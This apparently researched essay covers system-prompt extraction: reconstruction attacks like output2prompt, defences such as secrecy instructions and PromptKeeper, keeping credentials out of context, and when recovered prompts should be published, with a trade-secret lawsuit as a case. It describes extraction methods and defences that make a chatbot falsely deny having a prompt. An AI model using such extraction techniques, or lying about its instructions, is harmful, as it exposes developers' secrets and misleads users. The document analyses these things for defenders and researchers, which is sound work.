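where H(p) is a reader's uncertainty about the prompt before seeing the reply and H(p | r) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. It is zero only if the reply doesn't depend on the prompt at all, and a prompt that never affects the replies is useless. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the only way to guarantee perfect privacy is not to give the model the prompt.

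Researchers have trained models to reconstruct prompts from replies. An early method, published by Morris et al. in 2023, relied on the scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens, which many services don't show. Output2prompt, from 2024, uses only the text of the replies.

Jiang and colleagues tested output2prompt on the same 79 prompts. For each one, they asked the app four harmless questions, such as what it could be used for, and collected 64 short answers. A fairly small language model, trained on artificial prompts and the answers they produced, then generated a guess at the hidden prompt. None of the questions mentioned instructions, so a filter on users' messages would have been unlikely to block them.

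| Defence | Similarity of meaning | Overlap in words | Overlap in phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 33.6 | 5.4 |
| Secrecy instruction | 89.0 | 31.5 | 4.5 |
| PromptKeeper | 85.0 | 24.5 | 2.4 |
| No hidden prompt at all | 83.0 | 22.0 | 1.9 |

These scores also run up to 100. Output2prompt recovered very little of the wording, and its guesses reached a similarity of 83 even when there was no hidden prompt to find, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the scores. These differences suggest that the answers revealed some of what the apps were for, and that a secrecy instruction hardly changed this. PromptKeeper removed most of the difference, but it can do that only by replacing answers that follow the prompt with answers that don't.

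The method works better on some kinds of content than on others. The railway chatbot's refund policy shows in its answers, but the staff discount code has no effect on answers about train times, so no number of those answers will reveal it.

### Keeping secrets out of the context

If a secret doesn't affect the model's ordinary answers, the model usually doesn't need access to it. The developer can keep it in ordinary software, as OWASP advises, so that extraction requests can't reveal it.

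Yang and colleagues describe a popular travel-planning app whose developer had put an API key for Amap, a Chinese map service, into the system prompt so that the model could plan routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could immediately use the key at the developer's expense. Such access secrets appeared in only 1.6 percent of the leaks, or roughly 17 of the 1,064 leaking apps.

A safer design keeps the key out of the context by giving the model a tool that accepts a starting point and a destination. The model fills in both, and the developer's server adds the key, sends the request to the map service and returns the route.

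The railway company could treat its discount code the same way. The chatbot would pass any code a customer typed to the server, which would return only "valid" or "invalid" and limit the number of tries.

Access rules need similar care. For example, if a tool looks up bookings by number, the server should check that the booking belongs to the logged-in user, and identify that user from the login, not from anything the model writes. The server will then refuse a request for someone else's booking, even if a user has persuaded the model to make it.

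This takes more work than writing a sentence in a prompt, and the builder needs somewhere to run the software. It also doesn't protect commercial know-how that consists of the instructions themselves, as in ChatGPT's study mode. The other defences can still make copying such instructions slower and less exact.

### Declining to share a prompt or denying that it exists

A chatbot can keep its prompt private without lying, by saying that it has instructions it won't share. Denying that the instructions exist adds very little protection, since users of a commercial app can assume it has some. It also misleads people and makes true denials harder to believe.

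Some defences nevertheless produce false answers. Instruction-hierarchy training can lead a model to deny having a system prompt, and PromptKeeper can have a similar effect. If a customer asks the railway chatbot what rules it follows and the first reply quotes the prompt, PromptKeeper discards that reply and has the model answer with the dummy prompt in its context. The model may then list the dummy's rules as its own. The customer couldn't tell, and asking again would probably produce the same rules because the model would be copying a real text.

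Jiang and colleagues intend the second reply to look as if nothing had leaked, because a refusal can confirm a guess. But a refusal confirms a guess only if the chatbot's decision to refuse depends on whether the guess is right. A chatbot that declines every request to repeat or confirm its instructions, even when the guess is wrong, reveals nothing about their content and says nothing false. In practice, it would sometimes refuse harmless requests too, because it can be hard to tell whether a sentence a user wants repeated is meant as a guess.

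Developers' own rules are also relevant to preventing extraction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised users of ChatGPT and its other consumer products "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior", mostly through the Spec itself. It also promised further transparency when it significantly changed a model's behaviour by other means, such as system messages, especially where people's fundamental rights might be at stake.

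A company can keep that promise without publishing its prompts word for word. A rule against mentioning goblins could stay private, but a rule against telling people they can complain to a regulator, like the one in WhatsApp's hidden notes, probably could not. The promise covers OpenAI's own products, not the apps other companies build on its models.

OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another update on 29 October, with new guidance on topics including human intent, oversight and memory.

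Researchers compare defences using leakage scores, which measure how much of the prompt a reply contains. A model that says "I can't share my instructions" therefore scores the same as one that falsely says "I have no instructions". A developer who chooses a defence by these scores alone could end up with a chatbot that lies about its prompt.

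## When should a prompt or format that was found be published?

Whether to publish a recovered prompt or format depends mostly on what it contains. It also depends on how much of it is already public, since companies and hobbyists have published many prompts and formats.

### What is already public

Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its chat apps in an archive dating back to July 2024. In April 2026, Willison called the company the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. He had Claude Code split the archive into a separate file for each model so he could compare the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 line by line. But Anthropic had left out the tool descriptions when he wrote about the Claude 4 models, so he had to use leaked copies.

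xAI also had a public repository for Grok's prompts in 2025. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote, in a post that has since disappeared, that the company left its prompts unprotected on purpose so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. But the repository lacked the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies, so Willison suggested making it update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

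The prompts of open-source programming assistants, such as Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, are public too. So are some context formats, including Harmony and the chat templates that ship with other open-weight models.

Hobbyists have collected many of the prompts that companies didn't publish. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite two GitHub repositories that hold the prompts of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, and details of their tools. They report over 137,000 stars but don't say whether that covers one repository or both. Any GitHub user can add a star, which works as a bookmark, so the figure measures the collections' popularity, not their accuracy.

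### What another copy adds

If a text is already public, publishing it again does little harm and little good. The harder cases are texts that only some people have. Say that A people would misuse a text and a share a of them already have it, while B people would simply like to read it and a share b of them have it. Publication then gives the text to

(1 − a) × A more people who would misuse it, and

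(1 − b) × B more people who would just read it.

Publishing a rule from a prompt tends to help ordinary readers more than people who want to misuse it, because those with a strong reason to misuse a prompt are also the most likely to have extracted it already. Suppose 20 people want to exploit the railway chatbot's rule against offering refunds to harm the company, and 15 of them have already extracted it. Suppose also that 10,000 customers would like to know about the rule, but only 100 do. Publishing it would then inform five more people who want to exploit it and 9,900 more customers.

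The discount code is different because customers can use it without any skill or ill will. Publishing it would let most of those 9,900 readers cost the company money, so the fact that a determined person could have extracted it anyway is a poor excuse for posting it.

Earlier publication counts only if it covers the same text. Someone who extracts a long prompt from Claude's app should compare it with Anthropic's archive first. The matching text is still evidence that the company uses the prompt it published, but the new information is in the differences. In xAI's case, a few missing lines would have been more useful to the public than another copy of the whole prompt.

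Finding a leaked copy in someone's collection also doesn't give anyone permission to spread it further. If the copy contains a customer's address, each new posting makes the address easier to find.

### Reasons to publish

Users have an interest in knowing the rules behind the answers they receive, especially rules that work against them, such as an instruction to deny being an AI. So do people who build software on a model. When Willison found that OpenAI was adding hidden text to his GPT-5 requests, he wrote that he wanted to know everything that goes into the model. A programmer who can't see such text may spend hours searching their own code for a change that OpenAI made.

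Recovered text is useful as a check on what companies choose to publish, because outsiders can't tell whether a company's summary of its rules is accurate without something to compare it with. An accurate summary is probably enough for most users, since few people want to read thousands of words about file formats.

Publication also lets other people check the finder's work. Willison made this easy when he posted the instructions he had recovered from ChatGPT's study mode with a link to the conversation that produced them. Readers could see what he had asked and try it themselves.

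However, a published text can end up in the training data of later models, which makes new extractions harder to judge. A finder can reduce this problem by withholding one or two distinctive sentences. If someone else later recovers a prompt that includes those sentences, neither that person nor the model can have copied them from the finder's post. This works only if nobody else has published the full text, and it does not help if the withheld sentences are the ones the public needs to see.

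Another reason to publish, which Zheng and colleagues give in their impact statement, is that developers can't defend themselves against attacks they don't know about. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. OWASP already tells developers not to treat prompts as secret, and developers learn little from one more chatbot's leaked prompt. They might learn more from a new kind of request, but a researcher can describe it without printing the prompts it recovered.

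Developers may also learn more from a direct message than from a paper. In HouYi, a 2023 study that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues summarize, researchers attacked 36 commercial AI apps and found 31 vulnerable, in some cases to theft of their prompts. Ten of the companies confirmed the flaws. Besides warning the developer, direct contact can give researchers confirmation from someone who knows the true text, which they can't get from conversation with the model.

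### Reasons to hold back

Credentials and personal data are the clearest reasons not to publish a prompt in full. A finder can usually remove them and publish the rest. For example, readers don't need to see a travel app's map-service key to learn that the app kept one in its prompt. But a key removed from the post is still in the app's context, where someone else can extract it, so the finder should tell the developer before publishing anything that shows where to look.

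Small developers have more to lose from publication than large ones, since the prompt may be most of their product. Publishing it gives a copy to people who would not have tried to extract it, even if a determined competitor could have done so anyway. The public gains very little from reading the complete instructions for a bot that writes birthday poems. If one line in the prompt is objectionable, such as an instruction to collect children's names, the finder can quote only that line.

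Publishing an undocumented context format could help people forge messages, mainly if the application turns markers that users type into real special tokens. The application's developer can fix that flaw, so the developer should hear about it before the public does.

The remaining danger is blaming a company for something it did not write or do. In July 2025, Willison shared a report that Grok 4 Heavy, unlike the ordinary Grok 4, refused to show its system prompt. The user had asked the model whether its prompt included an instruction to refuse, and it had answered yes. This looked like hypocrisy because the company had promised openness.

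Willison soon added two corrections. The refusal might have been a display error, since Grok's prompt seemed to contain tags that the website failed to show properly. Another user had recovered a text by avoiding the tags, but Grok 4 Heavy could search the web, so it might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt there and repeated it. Willison concluded that outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right.

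The model's "yes" was weak evidence because the question had suggested the answer. A finder can avoid most such mistakes by asking the company about the text and labelling it as unconfirmed, keeping the label if the company doesn't reply. If a mistake is still published, a correction attached to the original post, like Willison's, reaches more of the people who believed it than a separate post would.

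### What three research teams released

Zhang and colleagues published their code and data. The hidden prompts in their main experiment came from public sources, so the release didn't expose any developer's secrets. But it made the method easier to repeat, both for other researchers and for people who wanted to steal prompts.

Zheng and colleagues had more to decide, because their agent, JustAsk, questioned real products. They released the agent in January 2026 and opened their gallery of extracted prompts in February. They say they will redact any prompts that users submit. In the paper's appendix, they blacked out much of the models' output but printed many of their own requests in full.

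It seems better to have published the extracted texts and held back the requests, at least for the weaker results. Most of the texts were too generic to help anyone attack anything, but a thief can take a request that worked on one model and try it on others. Other researchers need the requests to repeat the experiment, but the team could have sent them to researchers who asked, or waited to print them until the companies had responded.

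According to the paper's ethics section, the team followed the principles of coordinated disclosure, which in computer security normally means telling the affected company first and agreeing on a publication date. The section doesn't mention contacting any company. The researchers justify their approach by saying that they describe weaknesses common to many systems and don't target particular ones. That justification fits the paper's overall statistics better than a gallery where each entry names a company.

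They also argue that the techniques need only the access any user has, and that their contribution is to make extraction more systematic and efficient. That efficiency could lead to more theft, because a thief who would not spend a week questioning one chatbot might run a free program that questions forty. The gallery's disclaimer forbids prompt theft and unauthorized extraction, which may discourage honest users, but the team has no practical way to enforce it.

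Their two main claims about harm are also hard to reconcile. They write that developers should treat prompts as effectively public, which would make the gallery nearly harmless. But they also call extraction the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack, because a prompt can reveal when a model refuses and which exceptions it allows. If that is right, publishing accurate prompts helps attackers. The argument for the gallery is most convincing for generic texts, which reveal little, and for prompts that companies had already published, and least convincing for detailed, unpublished rules about security.

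Zoppi Serpa and colleagues were more cautious. They put the complete record of their audit, including the conversations between their agent and the models, in a private repository on Hugging Face. Their paper prints the system prompt they used, and even the secret code, because it was a random string that protected nothing. The sensitive part was the collection of requests that had worked on 296 models. Keeping it private makes misuse harder, but readers then have to trust the researchers or ask them for access.

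The repository includes SHA-256 checksums for some of the files. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different string. Someone who extracts a text could post its checksum that day and publish the text months later. Anyone could then confirm that the two match, which would establish the earlier date.

A dated checksum, published before the text itself, would show that the text existed on that date, but not that it came from the company. If the text is short, such as a discount code, someone could compute the checksum of every likely code until one matched. The finder can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before computing the checksum and keeping the string secret until the text is published.

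### Prompts that change

A recovered prompt can go out of date quickly. The tool description for Claude-powered apps that Willison published on 25 June 2025 was out of date by 31 July, when he added a link to the new details. In November, Anthropic added a passage about rude users to the prompts of existing models Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so a model's name isn't enough to identify its prompt.

Zheng and colleagues describe their collection as a snapshot from January 2026 and say that companies may change their prompts at any time. A reader who finds one of these texts a year later could easily mistake it for the current prompt.

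A useful publication gives the date, the product, the type of account, and whether tools and web search were on. It should also state how many attempts the finder made and how many returned the same text. With these details, a company can look up the version it was using at the time. Without them, the company can truthfully say that the text is not its current prompt, and readers can't tell whether it used to be.

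How quickly prompts change also affects how long a finder should wait for an answer. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish. It makes sense to wait until the company has replaced a leaked password. But if the finder waits a long time to publish a rule that misleads customers, the company could quietly remove the rule first, and nobody else could then check the claim.

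### Terms of service and bug bounties

A finder may have agreed to terms of service that forbid extraction or reverse engineering. A finder who breaks them can lose an account or face a claim for breach of contract, even if the recovered text contains nothing secret. Zheng and colleagues stress that they used standard access and respected rate limits. That is relevant to whether they disrupted a service, but doesn't show whether each company's terms allowed their questions.

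Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws and usually promise not to sue those who follow the rules. This protection normally covers only flaws within the program's scope, and a leaked prompt may fall outside it. Under Google's 2023 criteria for AI products, for example, reports of prompt extraction qualified only if the extracted text contained sensitive information. This limit is sensible for a payment scheme, since revealing a rule about tone is not a security flaw. But it may leave someone who finds a deceptive but harmless-looking instruction with no official way to report it.

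*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a broader system, with a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared way to send each report to all the companies it concerns. Shared reporting would be useful for extraction findings, because a request that works on one company's model often works on others, and a researcher with results for 296 models can't reasonably negotiate with every developer separately.

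### OpenEvidence and Pathway Medical

Trade-secret law may also apply. In the United States, information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act counts misrepresentation as an improper means of getting information, but not reverse engineering. Extracting a prompt or format could resemble either, depending on the method.

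In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which offers a chatbot for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical and Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, in Massachusetts. In its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence called its system prompt one of its "crown jewels" and accused the defendants of trying dozens of times to extract it. It also alleged that Mullie had opened his account with the professional identification number of someone in Florida.

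Besides its trade-secret claim, OpenEvidence sued under the federal law against computer hacking, the ban on bypassing technical protection for copyrighted works, and unfair competition laws, and for breach of its terms of use. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reported that lawyers and law professors found the trade-secret claim the most interesting. Such a claim can lead to large damages and court orders against using the information.

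OpenEvidence accepted that companies may test each other's products, which it compared to a soda maker buying and tasting a rival's drink. It considered extracting a prompt more like sneaking into the rival's building to get the recipe.

The comparison is incomplete because a chatbot, unlike a bottle of soda, can reveal its recipe to anyone who types the right question into the ordinary text box. *Will AI Upend IP?* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) explains that courts usually give the visible parts of a product much less protection than its hidden workings. A system prompt is normally hidden, but the visible part of the product can display it.

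Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) countered that the accusations rested on a single 15-minute chat in November 2024, and that OpenEvidence never claimed the chatbot had revealed any part of its prompt. The complaint quoted Mullie's messages without the chatbot's replies, which Pathway said all stated in some form that the question was outside the service's scope.

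Pathway also said that Mullie had used his real name and email address. As a Canadian doctor, he had no American identification number, and OpenEvidence's own employees had entered invalid numbers to try Pathway's product. Pathway argued that the hacking law did not cover a public website. It pointed out that Anthropic publishes its prompts, and that OpenEvidence had not shown its prompt to the court, even under seal.

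Each document argues one side's case, so neither is a neutral record of what happened. Still, Pathway makes a good point about the missing replies. A list of requests proves that someone tried to extract a prompt, but only the replies can show whether the attempt worked. OpenEvidence itself wrote that the full extent of what Pathway had obtained was unclear.

Pathway's remark about Anthropic is weaker as a legal argument, because one company's decision to publish its prompts doesn't make another company's prompt public. But the remark does count against the idea that every system prompt is a valuable secret.

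The court never resolved these arguments in the Pathway case. In August 2025, Doximity, an online network for doctors that OpenEvidence had sued separately in June, announced that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit on 23 October. It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations in one of its other cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

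That dispute also ended a year later. *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (Manganis, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the judge on 15 October 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle the lawsuit and a counterclaim. On 20 October, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) confirmed that OpenEvidence and Doximity had settled.

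The settlement gives other finders little guidance. Rutledge (2025), writing about the Doximity suit, asked whether details can still be a trade secret if a model freely outputs them. The answer may depend on how easily they can be extracted. A finder who needed only one plain question has a fair argument that anyone could readily discover the prompt, but the argument is much weaker if it took thousands of messages and a false identity.

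It is also uncertain whether the owner has met its duty to take reasonable measures to keep the prompt secret. A company could point to the secrecy instruction in its prompt and to its filters. A defendant could answer that such instructions often fail and that OWASP had warned developers not to rely on them. A court might still accept the instruction as reasonable, since the law doesn't require perfect protection.

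Unlike Pathway, researchers usually have no competing product and can use their own names, which helps them. But publishing a prompt ends its secrecy for good, while a competitor who extracts one has every reason to keep it private. A company that sued over publication could therefore claim a larger loss. Anyone who plans to publish a commercial prompt in full should get legal advice first, particularly since the law differs between countries.

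### Disclosure to government buyers

Since 2025, the US government has treated system prompts as something a buyer may reasonably want to see. That July, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order told the Office of Management and Budget to write guidance that would let companies meet its transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents.

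Under the order, disclosing the prompt is one option among several, and the prompt goes to the agency, not the public. This weakens the claim that a company can't show its prompt to anyone without ruining its business. It also offers a possible compromise for other settings, since a regulator or an independent auditor could read a prompt in confidence and report only the rules that harm users.

### Which findings to publish

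The table assumes that the finder has no duty of confidentiality and obtained the text without breaking into anything.

| Finding | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a rule that affects users | Publish the relevant lines with the date and method, and say whether the company has confirmed them | Users benefit from knowing the rule, and quoting only what matters limits the harm to a small developer |
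| Published context format | Publish, and link to the official version | Forgers can already read it |
| Undocumented context format | Report privately first if typed markers act as real ones; otherwise publish it as unconfirmed | The developer may need time to fix the software, and the model may have guessed the format |
| Credential | Report privately at once, and redact it from anything published later | Any reader could use it, and the developer can replace it |
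| Personal data | Report privately first, then redact names and any details that identify someone | The person never agreed to publication, and nobody can replace a medical history the way a developer replaces a password |
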